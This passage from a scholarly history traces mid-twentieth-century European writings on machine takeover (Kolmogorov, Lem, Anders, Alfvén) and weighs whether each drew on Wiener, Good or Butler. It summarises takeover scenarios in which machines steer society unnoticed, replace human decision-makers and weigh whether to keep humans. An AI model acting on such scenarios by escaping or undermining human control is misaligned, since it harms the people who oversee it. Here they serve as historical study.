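Kolmogorov asked whether machines could reproduce themselves, and whether this could lead to a progressive evolution that produced machines much better than the first. He also asked whether machines could have emotions, want things and set themselves tasks their designers had not given them. He saw no obstacle in principle to any of this, or even to building a fully living being out of digital parts. These ideas include most of what a takeover warning needs, because a machine that keeps getting better and chooses its own tasks might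 easily choose one that people dislike. But Kolmogorov did not draw that conclusion. He called the fear of automata unreasonable and wanted people to feel satisfaction that they could create such things.

The lecture is therefore not a takeover warning by the definition used for the English texts. Its evolving machines resemble those in the self-improvement argument, but they improve by reproducing, and Kolmogorov does not say that the process would speed up. A listener could easily have imagined the danger, and some evidently had, since Kolmogorov needed to reassure them.

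Far more was in print in Russian by March 1961 than when Dneprov wrote about his crabs:

| Russian edition | Year | Could Dneprov have used it? | Could Kolmogorov have used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Avtomaty*, a collection on automata | 1956 | yes | yes |
| Wiener, *Cybernetics* (text of 1948) | 1958 | only if he finished late | yes |
| Wiener, *The Human Use of Human Beings* | 1958 | only if he finished late | yes |
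| W. Ross Ashby, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* | 1959 | very unlikely | yes, he wrote an introduction to it |
| Turing's 1950 paper, with a text by von Neumann | 1960? | no | yes, if the date is right |
| Wiener, *God & Golem, Inc.* | 1966 | no | no |

Borshchev, Rokhlin and Ul'in (1961), in *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, cite the 1956 collection when discussing robots that behave like people. The collection is apparently the Russian edition of *Automata Studies*, an American book that includes a paper by Ashby on designing an "intelligence-amplifier".

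*Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski 2018) records that Kolmogorov wrote the introduction to the Russian translation of Ashby. This is better evidence than any resemblance between texts, because it shows that he was working with English cybernetics two years before the lecture. If the Turing volume did come out in 1960, von Neumann's contribution to it is an obvious source for Kolmogorov's questions about reproduction. Von Neumann had argued that a machine above a certain level of complexity could build another as complicated as itself, or more so.

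In a letter about a popular account of his ideas, Kolmogorov remarked that they seemed not to be new at all and that many people in the Soviet Union shared them. He may have been modest, or he may have wanted to calm the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh, who he thought might object to a popular account appearing before a proper scientific paper. Still, the remark makes it unlikely that he came up with the ideas independently. The lecture shows how freely a leading Soviet scientist could discuss evolving machines by 1961, but it doesn't anticipate the warnings of Wiener or Good.

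### Lem and the English dictionary

Stanisław Lem, Poland's best-known science fiction writer, published *Dialogues*, a philosophical book on cybernetics, in 1957. The Polish translation of Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* followed in 1960 (Majewski and Ziemian, *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema*, 2025), and that of *Cybernetics* in 1971. A historian relying only on the translation dates would conclude that Lem had worked out his ideas without Wiener.

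Lem said he read *Cybernetics* in the original English. From 1948 to 1950 he attended a seminar in Kraków run by the psychologist Mieczysław Choynowski, who wrote to research institutions in Canada and the United States to ask for books. In an interview that Majewski quotes, Lem recalls seeing the books, being unable to read them, and setting out to learn English. He began with *Cybernetics*, which he read slowly with a dictionary, "almost like Champollion deciphering the hieroglyphs".

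Lem read *Cybernetics* about twenty years before it came out in Polish. Its social warnings come well before most of the mathematics. He would have had to look up many of the words, so he is unlikely to have skimmed the warnings.

Lem gave the interview decades later, and memories of early reading are often unreliable. But in a 1962 essay he had already recalled that, eleven years earlier, a learned committee deciding the fate of his novel *The Magellan Nebula* had accused him of smuggling in cybernetics, which he had tried to disguise as "mechaneuristics". By about 1951, then, he evidently knew enough about cybernetics to think he had to disguise it.

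The interview establishes only that Lem read *Cybernetics*. The governing machine and the monkey's paw are in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which came out in 1950, the year Choynowski's seminar closed. Majewski writes that *Dialogues* draws largely on works by Wiener and Ashby that Lem read in English, but does not say when Lem first saw *The Human Use of Human Beings*. If *Dialogues* includes a detail found only in that book, such as the hundred pounds the father wishes for, Lem must have found a copy, or someone who had one, before 1957.

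### How much warning there is in *Dialogues*

According to the Polish Book Institute (2021), Lem decided in 1954 to tell people about the prospects cybernetics opened up. The speakers in his dialogues are Hylas and Philonous, borrowed from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. An unofficial Japanese translation, Lem's *Taiwa* (1957), lists eight dialogues. They begin with whether an exact copy of a person would be that person, then cover information and feedback, machine consciousness, and the transfer of a mind into a machine. The last two apply cybernetics to socialism and society.

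Ziemian describes the book as evidence of Lem's great faith in the new science, so it would be wrong to treat it as mainly a warning. A warning is most likely to appear in the discussion of socialism, since anyone who uses feedback to plan a society must eventually decide how much to leave to the machines. A passage there on handing government to a computer would be a delegation warning, and the first source to check would be Wiener's pages on the governing machine.

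Lem came closer to another of Wiener's themes in his novel *Eden*, which Ziemian dates to 1958. A spaceship crashes after somebody feeds wrong data into the automaton that calculates its course. The automaton itself could not have made a mistake. Its perfect obedience recalls the monkey's paw, but the crew gave it false information rather than a badly chosen purpose, and Lem soon drops the subject.

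Polish sources were also available, though they were hostile or at least cautious. The Polish edition of a Soviet philosophical dictionary called cybernetics "a reactionary pseudoscience" in 1955. In 1954, the journal *Myśl filozoficzna* had printed six dialogues by Stanisław Bogusławski, Henryk Greniewski and Jerzy Szapiro between a supporter of cybernetics and a Marxist critic. At the end, the supporter calls himself an ex-follower. Majewski thinks Lem probably read these dialogues and may have borrowed something from their form. This is possible, but Berkeley's dialogues explain the form just as well, and Lem openly used Berkeley's characters.

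According to Majewski, Lem never mentions the Polish cyberneticists in his works and was entirely outside their movement. Ziemian is less certain and thinks scholars have badly neglected Lem's relations with the cyberneticists, probably because they have assumed that he learned cybernetics from English and Russian authors.

Lem learned cybernetics from Wiener, so *Dialogues* is not an independent Polish counterpart to Wiener's work. Establishing whether Lem also took a particular warning from Wiener requires comparing the passages.

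### *Summa Technologiae* and Good

Lem's second long work on technology, *Summa Technologiae*, resembles Good's essay on ultraintelligent machines but did not borrow from it. The first edition came out in 1964, a year before Good's essay. Lem says he wrote the book in 1963, and compares it to a climber's guide to the Alps, which describes the peaks without claiming that everybody must climb them.

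The chapter of Lem's *Summa Technologiae* to compare with Good is the one on "intelectronics", his word for the technology of artificial intelligence. It has successive sections titled "The Intelligence Amplifier", "The Black Box", "The Morality of Homeostats" and "The Dangers of Electrocracy". An intelligence amplifier would do for thinking what an engine does for muscle. Lem admits that nobody knows how to build one, but in a passage reproduced in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, he suggests getting round this by treating the amplifier as a black box and ignoring what goes on inside, "because we are only interested in the final outcome".

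Lem's warning is mostly about delegation. Suppose a society puts a machine in charge of its economy because it manages the economy better than any ministry. The machine gives no reasons that people could check. It may steer them towards its targets in small steps, none of which looks like an order, and they may not notice the steering. Lem dismissed the idea of a machine revolt as a myth that gives machines human motives.

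His black box differs from Good's machine in ways that the dates alone do not show:

| Subject | *Summa Technologiae*, 1964 | Good's essay, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| How people get the machine | treat it as a black box whose workings they need not know | design it from a theory of nerve cells |
| How people could lose control | hand over regulation to something they cannot check | build a machine that is not docile |
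| Obvious earlier source | Ashby on amplifiers and black boxes, Wiener on governing machines | Good's own lecture and essays |

Ashby had used both of Lem's main terms, "intelligence amplifier" and "black box". His paper on the intelligence amplifier was available in English from 1956 and apparently in Russian from the same year, and Lem read Russian. *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, which has a chapter on the black box, came out in Polish in 1961. By 1963 Lem could also read Wiener on the governing machine in Polish, and Wiener's 1960 *Science* article in English if a library had it. The part of *Summa* that most resembles Good's work could therefore well have come from Ashby.

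To make the self-improvement argument, Lem would also have had to describe the amplifier working on a better amplifier and claim that each would arrive sooner than the last. If the 1964 edition of *Summa* contains those steps, Lem anticipated Good's 1965 essay. Good still made the argument first, in a 1959 IBM report and again in his 1962 anthology. The anthology was on sale in English a year before Lem says he wrote *Summa*.

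Good credits Choynowski with a suggestion about machines that pose problems, and Lem had attended Choynowski's seminar. If Lem and Good both describe such a machine, each may have got the idea from Choynowski without reading the other.

An older English source is just as plausible. In *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts* (1986), an interview with the critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, Lem called the novelist Olaf Stapledon one of the "true eye-openers" among the authors he had read. In Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), a future human species breeds enormous artificial brains, which take control of their makers and later design a better species to succeed themselves. Lem did not say when he read Stapledon. He said in the same interview that he also read Čapek as a teenager.

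When asked about his literary influences, Lem replied, "I don't know how much I owe to whom." His failure to mention an author is therefore weak evidence that he had not read that author. Ziemian often felt, when reading Wiener, that he was reading a work by Lem, but he leaves open whether the resemblance reflects a deeper influence.

Lem could not have drawn on Good's 1965 essay for the first edition of *Summa*, published in 1964, but he could have read it before he published an expanded edition in 1967. A historian who quotes a modern translation as a text of 1964 has to check that the passage was in the first edition.

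### Evidence that could change these verdicts

| Text | Evidence to look for | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Crabs on the Island" | a dated manuscript, or the date on which the first printing went to the typesetter | could exclude both Russian editions of Wiener |
| "Crabs on the Island" | a note or loan slip that names Kemeny's or Moore's article | would establish access to the self-copying machine |
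| "Automata and Life" | drafts that mention Wiener's 1960 article | would suggest that Kolmogorov was answering Wiener when he called the fear unreasonable |
| *Dialogues* | a list of the books sent to Choynowski's seminar | could show whether Lem had *The Human Use of Human Beings* |
| *Summa Technologiae* | a letter or library record that puts Good's anthology in Lem's hands by 1963 | would make the 1962 essay a serious candidate |
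| *Summa Technologiae* | a passage on machines that design better machines, found in 1967 but not in 1964 | would reopen the case for the 1965 essay |

Choynowski's requests for books are a promising place to start because he sent so many. Even if his own papers are lost, an American or Canadian institution may have kept his letter and a record of what it sent to Kraków.

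## German and Swedish texts, 1956–1966

Lem worked through *Cybernetics* with a dictionary when he had no translation. In Austria, West Germany and Sweden, readers could order English books freely, and *The Human Use of Human Beings* had apparently come out in German and Swedish by 1952. Two authors from these countries published warnings resembling Wiener's or Good's. Günther Anders, a German philosopher who fled his country in 1933, lived in the United States before settling in Vienna in 1950. Hannes Alfvén, a Swedish physicist, published much of his research in English.

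### Promethean shame

Anders (1956), in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man"), begins his first essay with diary entries from March 1942. He had visited an exhibition of technology in California with an acquaintance he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders decided that T. was ashamed of having been born rather than engineered down to the last detail, as the machines were. He named this shame at the high quality of things people have made "Promethean shame", after the Titan who gave people fire.

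Anders answers three objections. The first is that people made the machines and should be proud of them. He asks who "people" are, since 99 per cent of them did not make the machines, and factory workers see too small a part of the work to recognise themselves in the product. Someone who meets a computing machine for the first time whispers, "My God, what it can do!" rather than boasting. The second objection is that nobody has ever observed this shame. Anders replies that people hide it, often behind a show of indifference. The third is that philosophers have complained for a century that modern life turns people into things. Anders replies that T.'s trouble was wishing he were a thing.

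Anders's best example is an American air force instructor who told cadets that the human being was a "faulty construction". Engineers constantly rebuild their products, but their own bodies have not changed since people lived in caves. People therefore seem rigid and out of date when judged by the standards of machines, and Anders calls adopting those standards desertion to the machines' camp. He also describes a dying man in a Californian hospital who complained that the doctors could not preserve him like fruit and had no "spare men" to replace him as they would a light bulb.

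The shame stems from what Anders calls the Promethean gap. The historian Morat (2006) explains this as the distance between people's ability to make something and their ability to imagine its consequences. Anders's main example is the hydrogen bomb.

Butler had also contrasted fast machines with slow living things, but in his treatise people submit because they need the machines. Anders adds another motive, that people may think the machine is the better sort of being.

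### The general and the "Electric Brain"

Anders found the decisive act of submission to a machine in the Korean War. In his account, General Douglas MacArthur proposed measures that could have started a third world war, and the authorities took the decision from him and gave it to an "Electric Brain", which they fed with data on the American and enemy economies. The machine could process only quantities, so dead people and ruined countries were entered as profit or loss, and nobody asked it whether the war would be just. Within seconds it calculated that the war would be a disaster for the American economy. MacArthur returned to civilian life and became president of an office-machine company, which Anders suggests, with considerable reservation, was his revenge.

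Anders names no source. He admits that the revenge may be fiction but presents the consultation as fact. MacArthur's fall can be explained without a computer, since President Truman dismissed him in April 1951 after he had openly opposed Truman's policy. MacArthur did join Remington Rand, which built computers as well as typewriters, and this may have contributed to the story. The story may also have grown from Admiral Joy's remark about a mechanical brain for international problems, which a Soviet critic mocked in 1953. The link would be Korea, where Joy had led the United Nations side in the armistice talks. Both explanations are guesses. Until somebody finds an earlier printed version, the story is evidence only of what Anders feared.

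Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* connects the episode with "damage and death", but in Anders's version the machine advises against a war. He still calls the consultation the greatest defeat humanity has ever inflicted on itself, because people had declared themselves unfit to decide and had dropped every question that a machine could not calculate.

The MacArthur story is an unusually pure delegation warning. Wiener warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that a machine might decide in ways people would not accept. Anders objects even when the machine decides well, because people have already lost something by asking it. The story also touches on the wrong-purpose warning, since the machine answers an accounting question when the real question was moral. However, the people who fed the machine chose that question, and it pursues nothing on its own. Anders grants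 that computing machines outdo people at some kinds of thinking, but he does not say that they will use this to gain control. The self-improvement argument appears in neither the shame argument nor the MacArthur story.

### Had Anders read Wiener?

Anders had certainly heard of cybernetics, Wiener's subject. In his essay on the atomic bomb, he writes that "cybernetic computing machines" are nothing but oracles and automatic consciences, which purr and take over the responsibility while the human being stands by, washing his hands. *The obsolescence of politics* (Nosthoff and Maschewski, 2019) quotes this passage as one of his few explicit remarks on cybernetics. An earlier German article, *„Passivität im Kostüm der Aktivität“* (Maschewski and Nosthoff, 2018), notes that he also rarely mentions the cyberneticists. The article links his theme of people adapting to machines with a basic concept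 of Wiener's, but does not show that Anders took the theme from Wiener.

No citation of Wiener has turned up, but someone should still search the whole book for the name. The notes to the essay on shame mention Freud, Heidegger, Walter Benjamin and the journalist Robert Jungk, but not Wiener. This is slight evidence that Anders did not draw on Wiener, because he was willing to give credit. He notes, for example, that after finishing the book he found one of his points already in Benjamin. However, he did not always give credit, since he credits nobody for the MacArthur story.

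Günther Anders did not need a German translation to read Wiener. He was living in America in 1948, when *Cybernetics* came out, and published an article in English on Heidegger that year. His German is full of American expressions, such as "computing machine", "to feed" and "faulty construction". He had also published in French, and could have read Dubarle's review about the governing machine if a copy of *Le Monde* reached him. One of his notes mentions a bomb test of May 1956, so he had years to read both before he finished his text.

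The two halves of Anders's argument date from different periods. If the diary entries are genuine, he had the idea of Promethean shame six years before Wiener published a book on cybernetics. He may have improved the entries for print, and the original notebook, if it survives, would show how much. But the entries do not mention computers, and the MacArthur story cannot be older than the Korean War.

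| Feature in Anders | Available from Butler? | Does it point to Wiener? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines develop faster than people | yes | no |
| People submit to machines without a fight | yes, but not out of shame | no |
| "Second industrial revolution" in the subtitle | no | weakly, as others used the phrase |
| A machine that decides on war | no | weakly |
| Right and wrong become correct and incorrect moves, as in chess | no | somewhat |
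| The word "cybernetic" | no | yes, perhaps at second hand |

The subtitle is less close to Wiener than it appears. Wiener's second industrial revolution was about workers who could not compete with machines, whereas Anders says explicitly that competition between old and new methods of production is no longer the issue and that the danger now comes from the products themselves. The chess comparison is closer, because Wiener had used chess to introduce machines that make political and military decisions.

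The shame argument is very probably independent of Wiener. The pages on computers probably draw on cybernetics, but it is unclear whether Anders learned of it from Wiener's books, newspapers or conversation, so any particular book is at most a possible source. Jungk's report on America, *Die Zukunft hat schon begonnen* (1952), is a good place to look next, since Anders cites it for the instructor's remark.

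Eight years before Wiener discussed it at length in *God & Golem, Inc.*, Anders described people handing a decision to a machine to escape the blame for it. Nothing suggests that Wiener had read him. Against the Current (2026) calls the English translation of the book recent, so readers without German waited about seventy years for it. The English title matches that of Arthur C. Clarke's 1962 chapter "The Obsolescence of Man" only because of the translation, since the German word is closer to "antiquatedness".

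### Alfvén's history of the future

The Stockholm publisher Bonniers brought out *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen* in late 1966 under the pseudonym Olof Johannesson. Within a few weeks the Swedish public knew that the author was Alfvén, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics four years later.

Alfvén (1966), in *The Tale of the Big Computer*, has a historian of the distant future explain that computers are the purpose of evolution. Nature could not produce one directly from minerals, so it took a detour through living things. People deserve respect because they were clever enough to build what nature could not. The history then runs as follows:

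1. Early computers correct mathematical tables, translate texts and take over routine thinking. Schools, courts, medicine and government follow.
2. People follow the computers' advice in more and more fields, until the historian ventures to call it commands.
3. A device implanted in a nerve connects everyone to the computer network.
4. A human error sets off a worldwide power failure. Nobody knows any longer how to supply food and water, and most people die.
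5. The survivors rebuild society from archives and museums, and decide to keep people out of its most important functions. Computers learn to repair and copy themselves.
6. Supercomputers consider whether to keep human beings, out of nostalgia or as a reserve in case of another disaster.

Triple Canopy's *The Tale of the Big Computer*, an essay on the book and an unfinished opera based on it, describes the historian as a computer, but the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Johannesson, Olof* says the historian may be human.

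The historian justifies the handover with a "Sociological Complexity Theorem", which compares politics to weather forecasting. Before computers, a forecast for three days ahead took more than three days to calculate. Governments had the same trouble, because a reform works only if

time to study society + time to decide + time to act < time until conditions change

and in a technical society conditions change too soon. Adding more people does not help, since they have to communicate by slow speech and writing. The historian concludes that no human organisation could ever have built a society that was both stable and progressive.

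Wiener made a similar comparison of speeds in his 1960 article, but he wanted people to stay involved because machines are fast, whereas Alfvén's historian wants people out of the way because they are slow. Alfvén may have read Wiener and inverted his argument as satire, but he could also have arrived at the idea as a physicist waiting for a calculation to finish.

The book contains warnings about delegating to machines and about being outstripped by them, both given by a narrator who approves of everything. Triple Canopy describes it as neither utopian nor dystopian, or as both at once. Like *Erewhon*, it is ironic but still counts as a takeover warning.

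| Feature in Alfvén | Butler | Wiener | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines continue evolution and succeed people | yes | only in reference to Butler | people left far behind, 1965 |
| People look after machines and help them multiply | yes | no | no |
| Computers run society | no, though people depend on machines | yes, as a danger | advice on politics and economics, 1962 |
| Human groups think slowly because they rely on speech | no | no | yes, 1962 |
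| Machines copy themselves | with human help | yes, 1961 and 1964 | no, they design better ones |
| Human beings may be superfluous | no, machines need them | economically | yes, 1965 |

Butler could have supplied the overall plan. The remark about slow speech most closely matches Good, but many scientists who sat on committees must have thought the same. Good's most distinctive ideas, the accelerating explosion and the docile machine, do not appear in Triple Canopy's account of the plot. The chapter headed "Supercomputers" is the one to check for a machine that designs its successor.

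The word "symbiosis" is a better clue. Alfvén uses it for the whole period in which people and computers depend on each other, which he says is followed by an age of computers alone. In his 1960 article "Man-Computer Symbiosis", the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider also treated the partnership as an interim before machines came to dominate thinking. If the Swedish text uses the same word, Licklider is a more promising English source than Wiener or Good. Any scientist would have known the biological term, though, so the match is suggestive at best.

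### Where Alfvén got the idea

No statement by Alfvén about Butler, Wiener or Good has turned up. Triple Canopy gives the fullest account of how he came to write the book. His daughter Inger, a writer, asked him for a fairy tale for her five-year-old son, who was tired of Winnie the Pooh. In the first draft, two male engineers and a woman with red lips discussed the future of society, and Inger rejected it. He then decided to tell the story looking back from the future, a device he remembered from "an old failed German novel", and finished the book in a few summer months. *About the opera*, from KTH, the Stockholm university where he taught, also says the book began as a bedtime story and dates it to 1966.

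The German novel explains the form but not necessarily the computers. It is worth identifying because it may also have contained machines. Alfvén had also read Orwell and Huxley, whose best-known novels do not put machines in charge. Harry Martinson's space poem *Aniara* (1956), available to him in Swedish, includes a mechanical brain, but it does not rule anyone. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), a population dies when the machine supporting it breaks down, which is a closer parallel to the power failure.

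If he wrote the book in the summer of 1966, he could hardly have used Minsky's article, which came out that September, except in late changes to the proofs. Wiener and Good had already published on the subject.

Alfvén probably did not need Wiener or Good for anything in the story, and no detail found so far suggests that he drew on either. Confidence in this conclusion should be moderate at most, because the supercomputer chapter could change it. Still, he was a physicist who worked in English and wrote about computers in 1966, so he had very likely met some of these ideas in that language, even if he could not have said where.

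### What reading English changes

For Anders and Alfvén, as for Lem, translation dates alone would wrongly exclude several English sources.

| Author | English text | Printed in English | Translation into the author's language | If one uses only the translation | If the author read English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anders | *Cybernetics* | 1948 | 1963? | excluded | open |
| Anders | *The Human Use of Human Beings* | 1950 | 1952? | open from 1952 | open from 1950 |
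| Alfvén | Wiener's article in *Science* | 1960 | none found | excluded | open |
| Alfvén | *God & Golem, Inc.* | 1964 | none found | excluded | open |
| Alfvén | Good's essay on ultraintelligent machines | 1965 | none found | excluded | open |

Alfvén may have read German too, as his memory of the novel suggests. If so, he could also have encountered the warnings in the German editions of *God & Golem, Inc.* and Good's anthology, both published in 1965.

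When an idea could have reached an author by many routes, borrowing is more likely but the particular source is harder to identify. Suppose an author certainly borrowed an idea that appears in ten English texts. If a translation record shows that only one of them could have reached the author, that one is the source. If the author read English and was equally likely to have come across any of the ten, each has only a one in ten chance of being the source.

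Anders's wording is also weak evidence of what he had read. He would have translated "know-what" himself or left it in English, so a translator's version of the term is unlikely to appear in his text. His English expressions prove little, because he had worked in California and picked up the language from the people around him. A marked copy of *Cybernetics* among Anders's books, or a letter in which Alfvén mentions Wiener, would be stronger evidence than any publication date.
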